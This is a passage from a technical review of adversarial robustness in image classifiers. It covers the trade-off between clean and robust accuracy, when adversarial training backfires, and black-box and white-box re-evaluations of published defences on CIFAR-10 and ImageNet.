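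Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in clean accuracy to training, and they have some evidence. Networks trained with robust methods did far better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap. For one TRADES model on CIFAR-10, the gap in robust accuracy fell from 42.7 to 26.5 points, and robust test accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, however, and remained about nine points below that of the standard network, so dropout did little to reduce the loss that Yang and colleagues attribute to training.

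### Losing clean accuracy for lack of data

In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) constructed a problem where the best predictor is both accurate and robust, but adversarial training does worse than standard training on clean inputs. Bad optimisation cannot be the cause, because the problem is convex and training can't get stuck in a poor solution.

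The task is to predict a number from a position on a line. Most inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie a small distance ε to either side of one. The target is the nearest whole number plus some noise. The true function is therefore a staircase with a flat step around each whole number, so moving an input by ε from a whole number shouldn't change the output. A straight line is almost as accurate because it passes through the middle of every step, but it isn't robust.

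With 40 training examples, standard training finds the straight line, which also works for whole numbers missing from the training set. Adversarial training must fit a flat step at each whole number in that set, and the more complicated curve that results is inaccurate at the missing ones. With 25,000 examples, no whole number is missing. Adversarial training then comes close to the true staircase and has a lower clean error than standard training.

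If the right output is the same everywhere, the robust function is a flat line, the simplest kind of function, and adversarial training lowers clean error at every sample size. So whether adversarial training raises or lowers clean error in this model depends on whether the robust function is harder to learn than the fragile one.

A second paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), shows how even a correctly labelled extra example can do harm. In one instance of its three-feature example, the true rule multiplies the features by the weights (1, 0, 1) and adds up the results. The training set has one input, (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Many rules fit it, and standard training picks the one with the smallest weights, (0, 0, 1). When a perturbed input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1, is added to the training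 set, the smallest weights that fit both inputs are (½, ½, 1).

The first weight has moved towards its true value of 1, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0. If the first two features have variances of 1 and 9, the average squared error on clean inputs rises from 1 to 2.5. The error rises because the rule for choosing among solutions treats all weights alike, although errors in some weights matter more. When every feature has the same variance, or when the examples are varied enough to determine all the weights, the extra data cannot increase the clean error.

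Both papers recommend robust self-training, in which a standard model labels many unlabelled inputs and robust training then uses them alongside the original labelled data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in noiseless linear regression, this method achieves the lowest possible robust error without raising clean error above that of standard training. On the staircase, the method removes most of the trade-off.

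### Where the two sides disagree

The disagreement depends on whether a permitted perturbation can change the most likely label. In the constructions of Tsipras et al. and Zhang et al., it can, so a classifier that is as robust as possible must lose some clean accuracy, whatever the training method or amount of data. Yang et al. and Raghunathan et al. assume that permitted perturbations never change the most likely label. Under that assumption, a classifier with no trade-off exists, and any loss comes from the training method or the sample size.

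Small changes to photographs don't change what people see in them, which favours the second assumption. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than the best networks on some benchmarks. The networks may get their extra accuracy from features that people ignore and an attacker can alter. Even if a perfect robust classifier exists, a network trained to ignore those features could lose accuracy.

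A third explanation, that the networks are too simple to be both accurate and robust, looks weaker. Raghunathan and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 network that classifies all its training images correctly, even under attack, so it has enough capacity for the training set. It still fails on new images.

More training data should help decide between the two main explanations. If clean and robust accuracy conflict because of the data distribution, the loss of clean accuracy will persist as the training set grows; if the problem is sample size, the loss should shrink. Experiments have given conflicting results. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew, and that adversarial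 training never reduced clean accuracy on MNIST. They attribute the MNIST discrepancy to different starting weights. They also predict that enough data would eliminate the loss on CIFAR-10, but this is an extrapolation. Bunzel's survey of robust models doesn't show which explanation is right either, because existing training sets may still be too small.

Newer work hasn't settled the argument. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) supports the view that the data cause the loss of clean accuracy. It studies a simplified transformer that learns to classify from labelled examples in its input, where each class is a normally distributed cloud of points. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training leaves clean error above the minimum by a fixed amount, except in special cases. One would expect a loss here because normal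 clouds overlap. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) also finds a trade-off in a linear setting.

By contrast, *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the most robust classifier possible with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error. It allows classifiers of any shape and assumes that the classes' densities change smoothly enough near the Bayes boundary. For a perturbation budget ε, the two decision regions then differ by a distance of at most order √ε, or order ε if the boundary is smooth. Morris and colleagues describe Tsipras and colleagues' result as being about linear classifiers, although it covers all classifiers. The two theorems are compatible because the Morris theorem concerns small budgets on a fixed distribution, while the Tsipras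 theorem needs a budget of at least 2η.

This result is hard to apply to images. It limits a distance between boundaries, not a change in accuracy. The version for finite data also needs on the order of ε^(−Cd) samples, where d is the number of input values and C is between 3/2 and 3. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, that is more than 10^6,900 images even with the smallest C, ignoring constants. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

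Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, offer more direct evidence that some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training is avoidable, at least for the small network they tested. They identified the CIFAR-10 training images that an attacker can get misclassified with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Shrinking or removing the training perturbations for these images had almost no effect on robust accuracy, and an appropriate reduction improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the remaining images made the network much less robust.

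*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes "probabilistic robustness", a weaker requirement that eases the trade-off by letting a classifier fail on a small proportion of the permitted perturbations. But an attacker who searches for these failures may find them, so a high score on this measure doesn't imply a high robust accuracy R.

### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

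In the results so far, adversarial training can still raise robust accuracy, which is its main purpose. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that it can lower robust accuracy instead. Their result requires a small training set and a "directed" attack, which uses its budget to remove evidence for the correct class. An example is covering part of an object while leaving it recognisable to a person.

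In their model, the first feature equals r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the remaining d − 1 features are random noise. The attacker can move the first feature by less than r/2, which is never enough to change its sign, so a classifier that uses only that feature is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The learner has n < d − 1 examples and chooses the linear boundary with the widest margin.

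Adversarial training with budget ε_train has the same effect as moving every training point towards the true boundary by that amount. The gap between the classes shrinks from r to r − 2ε_train. The noise features don't shrink, and with so few points in so many dimensions, they separate the training examples well by chance. The widest margin therefore relies less on the real signal and more on noise. For r = 12 and ε_train = 4, the weight on the signal relative to the noise falls to a third. The resulting robust error is

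Φ(−(r/2 − ε_train)/φ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is a positive quantity that depends on the random sample but not on ε_train. The error rises steadily with the training budget. If the noise has variance 1, φ is roughly √((d − 1)/n)/(r/2 − ε_test). With 1,000 features, 50 examples and a test budget of 4, that gives a robust error of about 0.4% after standard training and about 19% after adversarial training with a budget of 4.

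Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in real images. They trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 per class, and let the attacker black out one 2×2 square. At test time they tried every position of the square, so the robust accuracies are exact for this threat model. The table converts their error rates into the terms used here.

| Network | Clean accuracy, standard → adversarial training | Robust accuracy, standard → adversarial training | Clean cost L | Fall in boundary error | Gain G |
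|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 56% → 48% | 36% → 34% | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| ResNet50 | 55% → 47% | 38% → 32% | 8 | 2 | −6 |
| VGG11 | 60% → 52% | 45% → 37% | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| VGG16 | 59% → 50% | 40% → 35% | 9 | 4 | −5 |

All four networks did worse on both counts. The ResNet34 loss is small enough to be chance, but losses in all four networks are less likely to be. Adversarial training did make predictions more stable. For VGG11, the share of test images whose predicted label the attacker could change fell from 43% to 34%. But boundary error stayed at 15%, so the whole improvement came from images that the network already mislabelled before the attack, where stability does not improve accuracy.

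With enough training images, adversarial training raised robust accuracy against the same masks. The pattern was similar for photographs of birds under altered lighting, where adversarial training lowered robust accuracy when there were fewer than about 200 training images. Early stopping, a common remedy for overfitting, reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. With early stopping and 20 training images, robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after standard training. Searching more thoroughly for damaging masks during training made the CIFAR-10 results worse, although the usual advice is to train against the strongest attack available.

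These findings matter to anyone who has a few hundred labelled images and expects an attacker to cover part of the object. They don't apply to the usual ℓ∞ budgets on full datasets, where Clarysse and colleagues accept that adversarial training helps.

Some of the theory from 2026 describes other ways to lose robust accuracy:

- **Hard examples.** In the model of *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), robust accuracy falls steadily as more hard examples enter adversarial training. On test inputs whose useful signal is smaller than the attacker's budget, clean accuracy rises at the same time, so somebody who watched only clean accuracy would think that training was going well.
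- **Unlearnable examples.** *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) considers training sets in which a small share of the examples have no learnable signal. The network memorises their noise. Robust error on the training set goes to nearly zero, but on new inputs it is at least about one half. The theorem doesn't compare this with standard training, so it doesn't establish a negative gain.
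- **Fitting the training data exactly.** *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) finds that more data can make such models less robust when the attack is strong. This is a warning against treating a larger training set as a cure for everything.

A related failure occurs in single-step adversarial training, which saves compute by using one gradient step per image instead of several. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how accuracy under PGD can collapse to almost zero within a few epochs (passes through the training set) while accuracy under the single-step attack FGSM rises sharply, sometimes above clean accuracy. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so FGSM accuracy above that level shows that the attack has stopped working.

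### From a stylised distribution to a particular model

Tsipras and colleagues refute, with a counterexample, the claim that a robust model must be at least as accurate as a fragile one on every problem. Clarysse and colleagues also use a counterexample to refute the claim that adversarial training always improves robustness to the attack it trains against.

Predicting the figures for a particular network is much harder. The 19% limit depends on p and on the strength of the weak features, but photographs don't come divided into one strong feature and many weak ones. We therefore can't use the formula to calculate the highest robust accuracy that a CIFAR-10 network with 95% clean accuracy could have. The separation condition is easier to test, but a finite sample can only refute it, by containing two correctly labelled images of different classes less than 2ε apart.

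Theory also does not show whether a given model had to lose as much clean accuracy as it did. If another model has the same robust accuracy under an equally strong attack and higher clean accuracy on the same test images, then at least the difference in clean accuracy was avoidable. If no such model is known, the loss may be unavoidable, or researchers may not have found the right method yet.

The theorems above are also about how a classifier learns or which classifiers can exist, so they don't predict the effect of adding a purifier or an adaptation step to an already robust network. For those defences, the sign of G has to be determined by experiment.

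## Black-box experiments: the same attack on both models

Mahmood and colleagues provide the clearest controlled comparison with undefended networks. They ran the same black-box attacks on nine defences and on undefended classifiers: a ResNet56 with 92.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a VGG16 with 93.6% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Almost every defence was built on the same architectures, so most of any difference should come from the defence. They left out adversarial training, which can be combined with nearly all nine, to measure what each defence adds on its own.

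### How the attackers worked

None of the attackers can see the target's weights. Each trains a substitute model (a small network with four convolutional layers), runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the resulting images to the target.

The simplest attacker has the whole training set with its original labels and never queries the target, so the same perturbed images can be used against every defence. The adaptive attacker has 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, queries the target for their labels, and trains the substitute on those labels. It also makes new images by shifting the existing ones along the substitute's gradient, then queries the target for their labels too. For this attacker, "the same attack" means the same procedure, but each target gets its own substitute and therefore its own perturbations.

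Mahmood and colleagues generated adversarial examples with six attacks, each in targeted and untargeted versions. FGSM, PGD and two relatives of PGD (BIM and MIM) increase the loss within a fixed budget. C&W and EAD search for a very small change that makes the substitute misclassify the input. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.05 on CIFAR-10 (about 13/255, well above the usual 8/255) and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST.

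### The measure and its thresholds

The measure is the defended model's accuracy on the attacked images minus the undefended ("vanilla") model's accuracy under the same attack. This is the robustness gain G for one attack at a time. Mahmood and colleagues offer three rules of thumb for reading it:

| Vanilla accuracy under attack | What they ask of a defence |
|---|---|
| About 99% | No loss; a gain of zero is acceptable |
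| About 85% | A gain of 10 points may count as good |
| About 40% | A gain of at least 25 points |

Under the last rule, the attack fails more than half the time against the defended model. The researchers set the thresholds by their own judgement, and choosing 20 points instead of 25 would not have changed the experiments. The summary of results uses the 25-point threshold.

### What the nine defences gained

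The table gives CIFAR-10 results for untargeted MIM, which keeps a running average of past gradients so that the perturbation fits the substitute less closely. MIM was the most effective method against the vanilla network and, when the attacker had all the data, also against every defended network. All figures are in percentage points, except the vanilla accuracies in the last row.

| Defence | Method | Clean cost L | G, no queries | G, adaptive, 25% of data | G, adaptive, 100% of data |
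|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUZz-8 | Networks with secret image transformations must agree, or the input is rejected | 17.1 | +50.8 | +37.4 | +66.7 |
| Odds | Adds noise and flags inputs whose scores shift suspiciously | 21.4 | +23.3 | +16.1 | +31.9 |
| Feature distillation | Modified JPEG compression | 21.5 | +1.0 | −14.6 | +13.8 |
| BaRT-10 | Random series of image transformations | 44.1 | −1.9 | −20.8 | +12.3 |
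| ComDefend | A network compresses and rebuilds the image | 4.3 | −2.0 | +7.8 | +8.4 |
| DistC | Classifies the spread of outputs over random resizings | 9.6 | +1.6 | −11.2 | −1.0 |
| ECOC | Several networks output an error-correcting code | 3.7 | −0.3 | −18.3 | −3.0 |
| ADP | Networks trained to make diverse predictions | −1.5 | +0.1 | −18.5 | −11.2 |
| k-WTA | Discontinuous activation function | 5.3 | +0.1 | −25.8 | −12.4 |
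| *Vanilla accuracy* | | | *38.4%* | *59.7%* | *25.9%* |

On CIFAR-10, seven of the nine defenses gained less than 25 points under every attack by the adaptive attacker with all the data, although untargeted MIM left 74 points to gain. The exceptions were BUZz and Odds. Seven of nine also stayed below 25 points on Fashion-MNIST, where the exceptions were BUZz and BaRT. Averaged over the adaptive attackers, Odds gained 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST, so a defense's gain on one dataset is a poor guide to its gain on another.

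Mahmood and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 losses of ADP and k-WTA as slight, but under untargeted MIM they run from 11 to 26 points for every adaptive attacker with at least a quarter of the data. They suggest that k-WTA does worse because a difference in software slightly lowers its clean accuracy, but this accounts for about 5 points at most. Against the attacker who makes no queries, neither defence lost anything under untargeted MIM, although k-WTA lost 7 to 8 points under untargeted C&W and EAD. The large MIM losses appear only when the attacker trains a separate substitute for each target, perhaps because the ADP and k-WTA networks were easier to imitate.

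When the attacker's share of the data rose from 75% to 100%, BaRT-10's gain under MIM jumped from −0.1 to +12.3 points (last column) because the vanilla network's score fell from 39.2% to 25.9%. BaRT-10's own score barely moved, from 39.1% to 38.2%. The gain also doesn't extend to every method. Under untargeted C&W, BaRT-10 scored 40.5 points below the vanilla network against the attacker with all the data.

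### Which images the attackers started from

Some of the adaptive scores can't be robust accuracies in the sense used so far. For example, feature distillation scored 96.6% against untargeted C&W when the attacker had all the data, far above its clean accuracy of 71.3%. These tests most likely started from images that the model under test already labelled correctly, which would make the score one minus the attack success rate.

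Multiplying the score by clean accuracy converts it to robust accuracy. Under MIM, this gives feature distillation a robust accuracy of 28.3% and the vanilla network 24.0%, so the gain shrinks from 13.8 points to about 4. The conversion doesn't work well for BaRT, whose random transformations can change its prediction for the same image from one run to the next. The untargeted no-query scores show little sign of this problem. Among the defences that don't reject inputs, only ECOC scored above its clean accuracy, by 0.3 points under C&W. Targeted scores can exceed clean accuracy even without this problem, because the attack fails unless the attacked model outputs the specific wrong label the attacker chose.

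### BaRT-10: a robust loss that is mostly a clean loss

BaRT-10 was less accurate than the vanilla network under ten of the twelve no-query attacks on CIFAR-10. The largest gap, 45.7 points, came under untargeted C&W. That attack lowered the vanilla network's accuracy by only half a point, to 92.3%, and BaRT-10's by about two points, to 46.6%, so almost all of the gap already existed in their clean accuracies.

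Untargeted MIM caused a boundary error (A − R) of 54.4% on the vanilla network and 12.2% on BaRT-10. The identity from the previous section, G = (B_base − B_defended) − L, separates the reduction in attack damage from the loss of clean accuracy. The defence reduced the damage by 42.2 points but lost 44.1 points of clean accuracy, so accuracy under attack fell by 1.9 points. The clean accuracy of a random defence varies by a few points between runs, so the sign of this change is uncertain. The attack success rate fell from 59% to 25%, which on its own would make BaRT-10 look like a strong defence.

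On Fashion-MNIST the transformations reduced accuracy on ordinary images less. BaRT-6 lost 15.4 points on these images and gained 30.6 points under untargeted MIM by the attacker with all the data. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose the transformations separately for each dataset.

### How rejected inputs count

BUZz and Odds can refuse to label an input. In these experiments an attack succeeds only if the target gives a wrong label, so rejecting an adversarial image counts as a success for the defence. Rejecting a clean image apparently counts as an error. With this scoring, a defence that rejected every image would have 100% accuracy under attack and 0% on clean images.

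BUZz-8 labels 75.7% of clean images correctly, but it scored 99.8% under the no-query C&W attack and 92.6% under the MIM attack that gave the 66.7-point gain. These scores combine correct labels and rejections without reporting them separately. If only correct labels counted, BUZz-8 could score at most 75.7% under attack, about 52 points above the vanilla network's 24%, and its gain might be much lower. BUZz-8 may suit a system that can pass rejected images to a person, but not one that needs an immediate answer.

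The attack on BUZz-8 may also have been too weak. The adaptive attacker discards images that the target rejects, because its substitute model has no label for them, so the substitute has less training data. In a separate test on Fashion-MNIST, Mahmood and colleagues found that querying the target made the attack more effective against every defence except BUZz-8. They suspect the missing training data is the reason.

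### What a limited attacker can reveal

A large gain in these experiments is evidence of protection from an attacker who has training data and can query the model for labels, but who can't see inside it and relies on one small substitute model. Some real attackers fit this description. The gain is little evidence of protection from an attacker who knows BUZz's secret transformations or trains a better substitute. A low score applies more widely, because a white-box attacker could use the same perturbations. It therefore sets an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy.

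Conversely, if a model is truly robust, so that no permitted perturbation changes a label, no black-box attacker can find a perturbation that does. Mahmood and colleagues warn that white-box robustness does not guarantee black-box robustness, but their warning applies to *measured* white-box robustness, which gradient masking can inflate.

### Do models that resist white-box attacks resist black-box ones?

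Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, ran 13 black-box attacks on two ResNet-50 networks, one standard and one adversarially trained, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. At a budget of 4/255, eleven of the attacks changed the standard network's answer more than 40% of the time, and the best did so about 90% of the time. Against the adversarially trained network, every attack succeeded less than 17% of the time at that budget, and only three exceeded 20% at 16/255.

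They then attacked nine robust models from RobustBench. The table gives success rates for four of them, in order of resistance to AutoAttack. TREMBA uses other networks to learn a compact description of useful perturbations, then searches within that description by querying the target model.

| Robust model | AutoAttack (mostly white-box) | Square Attack | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.06% |
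| WideResNet-50 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.22% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.34% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.25% |

Black-box attacks succeed less often on models that better resist AutoAttack, but their success rate levels off among the best models. One exception combines a robust network with a standard one. It ranked second of the nine models against AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models with ordinary adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the standard network is the cause, because the attackers' substitute models ("surrogates") were also standard networks.

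These success rates count any change of answer and leave out clean accuracy, so they can't be converted directly into G. The attacks may also be poorly suited to the task. In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested multi-surrogate transfer attacks in 17 settings and found that they generalise badly to harder ones, including robust targets. Refining the attack by querying the target added little or nothing.

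### The same attack can favour one of the models

Black-box attacks are weak against robust models partly because of the choice of surrogate. Djilani and colleagues tested this with BASES, an attack that reweights its surrogates using the target's outputs. When they replaced standard surrogates with robust ones, its success rate against the robust Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, but its success rate against a standard ResNet-50 fell from 81% to 18%. Robust models' gradients resemble each other more than they resemble those of standard models, which probably explains both results. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also finds that adversarially trained surrogates produce examples that transfer better to adversarially trained targets.

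An experimenter who uses a standard surrogate for both models is therefore using one that suits the base model but not the defended model. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) has enough data to show how much this changes G. It reports nine transfer attacks against 78 CIFAR-10 models and 85 ImageNet models, with budgets of 8/255 and 4/255. The table converts the error rates for VNI-FGSM, one of the strongest attacks, into average accuracies.

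| Dataset | Surrogate | Undefended targets | Defended targets | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 14.45% | 84.32% | +69.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 70.18% | 70.53% | +0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | The better one for each group | 14.45% | 70.53% | +56.08 |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 41.84% | 69.99% | +28.15 |
| ImageNet | Defended | 65.16% | 63.59% | −1.57 |
| ImageNet | The better one for each group | 41.84% | 63.59% | +21.75 |

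With the same attack method and targets, the defences seem to add 70 points or nothing, depending on the surrogate. The third and sixth rows are the fairest measure of protection from a competent transfer attacker. Even these rows compare averages over two groups of different models, so they are less well controlled than Mahmood and colleagues' experiments.

The small loss on ImageNet also comes from the defended models' lower clean accuracy, which was 4.12 points below that of the undefended models. The attack with a defended surrogate added 10.6 points of error to the undefended models and 8.1 to the defended ones, but this difference of 2.55 points was too small to offset the gap in clean accuracy.

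### What an attacker gains from knowing that a target is defended

An attacker who wrongly assumes the target is undefended will choose the wrong surrogate. In the figures above, correcting this mistake lowers the defended models' accuracy by 13.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 on ImageNet. A sensible attacker won't misjudge the target so badly, however, because most operators who can defend a model have good reason to do so.

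Fenaux and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a zero-sum game in which the operator deploys a defended or an undefended model and the attacker picks a defended or an undefended surrogate. If the operator announces its choice, its best option for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet is a defended model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. If the operator keeps the choice secret, it does best to choose at random, deploying an undefended model 21.5% of the time. Because the attacker doesn't know which type of model is deployed, the expected error falls to 36.07%, which is 0.34 percentage points lower than with disclosure.

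Across nine attacks and two datasets, disclosing the defence gave the attacker no advantage in 7 of 18 cases and never more than 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, the advantage was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues take this as evidence that transparency can conflict with security. I agree that it can, but the effect is tiny compared with the gain from the defences themselves, and an operator who always deploys a defended model gets no benefit from secrecy once attackers expect a defence. An evaluator has little reason to hide the defence from the attacker, and testing with mismatched surrogates can overstate the gain from the defence by many points.

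## White-box re-evaluations of nine test-time defences

Black-box tests don't show what an attacker with full knowledge of the defence could do. Croce and colleagues examined this for nine test-time defences, six of which had appeared at major conferences. The developers had reported robust accuracies of roughly 50% to 79% on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues attacked each defended model in several ways and compared its robust accuracy with its base model's. The two models differ only in the test-time step, so any difference in true robust accuracy must come from that step.

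Seven of the nine defences alter the image before the classifier sees it. HD, AID-purifier and the anti-adversary defence came up earlier. The other four are:

- **Self-supervised purifier** (Shi and colleagues, 2021). The network also learns a task that needs no labels, such as recognising an image's rotation. At inference, the defence adjusts the image until the network does better on that task.
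- **Contrastive purifier** (Mao and colleagues, 2021). This works similarly, but the task is to give matching internal representations to different views of one image and distinct ones to other images.
- **Latent-distribution purifier** (Qian and colleagues, 2021). An auxiliary network guides a change to the image that should bring it closer to ordinary data.
- **Score-based purifier** (Yoon and colleagues, 2021). The defence adds random noise to the image, then removes it with a generative model trained on clean images.

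The remaining two defences modify the network's activations. Closed-loop control (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2021) corrects them layer by layer. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) introduced SODEF, which passes the network's final features through a differential equation meant to damp small disturbances.

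| Defence | Reported R | Re-measured R | Base model's R | G | Most effective attack | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | +5.6 | AutoPGD + BPDA | 59× |
| Self-supervised purifier | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | +3.7 | AutoPGD + BPDA | 518× |
| Latent-distribution purifier | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | +4.9 | AutoPGD | 4× |
| Score-based purifier | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | +33.7 | AutoPGD + EoT | 176× |
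| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 0.0 | RayS | 8× |
| SODEF | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | −1.7 | Transferred AutoPGD | 2× |
| HD | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | −2.0 | Transfer and AutoPGD + BPDA + EoT | 46× |
| AID-purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | −5.5 | AutoPGD + BPDA | 40× |
| Contrastive purifier | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | −1.0 | AutoPGD + EoT | 407× |

The budget is 8/255 except for closed-loop control, where it is 2/255. Croce and colleagues got the 34.5% for closed-loop control by rerunning the original kind of test. The defence's developers had claimed 50%.

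The reported figures were 5 to 13 points too high for the five defences with robust base models and 29 to 53 points too high for the four with fragile ones, which left more room for overstatement.

### Small gains over a fragile base model

Closed-loop control assumes that clean images produce activations close to a low-dimensional surface in activation space. At each layer, an auxiliary function estimates the nearest point on that surface, and the defence computes corrections that pull the activations towards it.

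In a follow-up paper, Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, derive an error bound that helps to explain the weakness. They split a perturbation z into a part that points away from the surface, z⊥, and a part that runs along it, z∥. After t layers, the remaining error is at most about

C · (αᵗ‖z⊥‖ + ‖z∥‖),

where C reflects how much the layers amplify disturbances and α is a number below 1 that shrinks as the control gets stronger. The full bound has further terms for the curvature of the surface and the nonlinearity of the network. The corrections shrink z⊥ at every layer, but they don't shrink z∥, because activations displaced along the surface still look like those of a clean image.

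The corrections can remove much of a perturbation computed on the base model, because the attacker had no reason to keep it on the surface. An attacker who includes the corrections in the calculation can look for perturbations that survive them, which probably accounts for much of the fall from 34.5% to 5.6%. The 5.6% was also measured at a quarter of the usual budget of 8/255. A larger budget can only help the attacker, so the model's robust accuracy at the full budget can't be higher than 5.6%.

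The self-supervised purifier has a similar problem. It lowers the loss on its second task, but an image with a low loss on that task can still be misclassified. An attacker only needs to find an image that stays misclassified after purification, and Croce and colleagues found one for all but 3.7% of test images. The purifier also makes each prediction 518 times slower.

AutoPGD on the complete defence was enough to lower the latent-distribution purifier's robust accuracy from the reported 65.1% to 12.6%. That is still 4.9 points above the undefended base model, which is more than sampling error would explain on about 1,000 images, where the standard error is about 1.3 points. But the defended classifier still fails on 87% of attacked images, so it isn't much use as a defence, and a better attack might reduce the gain further.

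### A larger gain, but half the claim

The score-based purifier is the only one of the nine defences with a large gain. It adds noise to the image, which partly masks the attacker's perturbation. It then moves the noisy image in small steps until it looks clean, using a generative model to estimate which direction will make the image look more like the clean images the model was trained on.

When Croce and colleagues used EoT to deal with the random noise, robust accuracy fell from the reported 69.7% to 33.7%.

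The purifier doesn't change the classifier's weights, so it may suit an operator who can't retrain. For an operator who can train or download a robust model, it is the worse choice. It makes inference 176 times slower, and each of the five robust base models in the table has robust accuracy at least 15 points higher than the purifier's without any test-time defence.

### Greater confidence in the same answer

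The anti-adversary defence shows most clearly how a large measured gain can arise without any change in robustness. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, start with the label that the base classifier f gives to an input x. They then search for a change γ that lowers the loss for that label, and classify x + γ instead of x. Their defended classifier is therefore

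g(x) = f(x + γ(x)).

An attack moves an image towards the decision boundary, and this step moves it away again. But the defence doesn't have access to the true label, so if the attacker has already pushed an image of a cat over the boundary into "dog", the defence makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label.

If the extra step never changes the predicted label, f and g give the same answer for every input, attacked or not, so they have the same clean accuracy and the same true robust accuracy at every budget. In practice the step changes a few labels, because it moves each pixel value by up to 0.30, almost ten times the attacker's budget, and can overshoot. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.04 points for the five CIFAR-10 models that Alfarra and colleagues tested under AutoAttack, and by 0.95 points for one CIFAR-100 model.

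Yet under AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of their best CIFAR-10 model rose from 60.53% to 79.21%. Most attacks use small changes in the classifier's scores to track progress. The anti-adversary step makes the scores confident on both sides of the boundary, so they give an attack little guidance until the label changes. This also affects Square Attack, which uses scores but no gradients. Under that attack, the same model's robust accuracy was 66.2% without the defence and 80.7% with it. The extra confidence doesn't affect RayS, which uses only the label.

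AutoAttack's 60.53% for the undefended model is lower than the 66.6% from RayS. The defended and undefended models almost always agree, so the defended model also misclassifies the perturbed images that AutoAttack found for the undefended one. This makes 60.53% a good approximate upper bound for the defended model too.

Alfarra and colleagues write that inputs that fool the base classifier also fool the defended one, but conclude that the base model's robust accuracy is a *lower* bound for the defended model's. That observation makes it an upper bound. The lower bound follows from the converse, that the defended model also gets right the inputs that the base model gets right. If both hold, the two models have the same robust accuracy and the defence provides no gain.

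They also call an attacker who knows about the layer the "least realistic" case and argue that black-box attacks matter more in practice. Their results against score-based attackers are impressive. With 10,000 queries, the NES attack reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 4.8%, but only to 72.7% with the layer added. This protection is useful if the attacker only uses NES. But RayS is also a black-box attack, and it needs less information from the model because it ignores the scores. An attacker with ordinary query access can therefore use RayS to get around the defence.

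The layer also slows inference more than its developers imply. They describe the overhead as "marginal", with two steps taking three forward and two backward passes through the network, but Croce and colleagues measured an eightfold increase in inference time.

### How a purifier breaks correct predictions

The other four defences start from robust base models and have negative measured gains. AID-purifier has the largest loss. Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021) presented it in *AID-Purifier* as an add-on that could improve even the best adversarially trained networks. They train its second network, a small discriminator, on activations from two layers of the main classifier.

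However, a change that makes an attacked image look less adversarial to the discriminator can also cause the classifier to mislabel it. An attacked image that the base model still classifies correctly may lie close to the decision boundary, and the change can move it across.

An attacker who knows the purifier can make this happen on purpose. If δ is the attacker's perturbation and γ the purifier's adjustment, the classifier sees

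x + δ + γ(x + δ).

The budget limits δ to 8/255, but it doesn't limit the sum of δ and the purifier's change. Adversarial training teaches the base model to resist perturbations within its training budget, and the purifier can move the image beyond that distance. The attacker can choose δ based on where the image will end up after purification, so the purifier's change may help the attack succeed.

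This account fits the purifier's losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and its gain on SVHN. The SVHN base model's robust accuracy was only 10.5%, so the purifier had few correct predictions to turn into errors.

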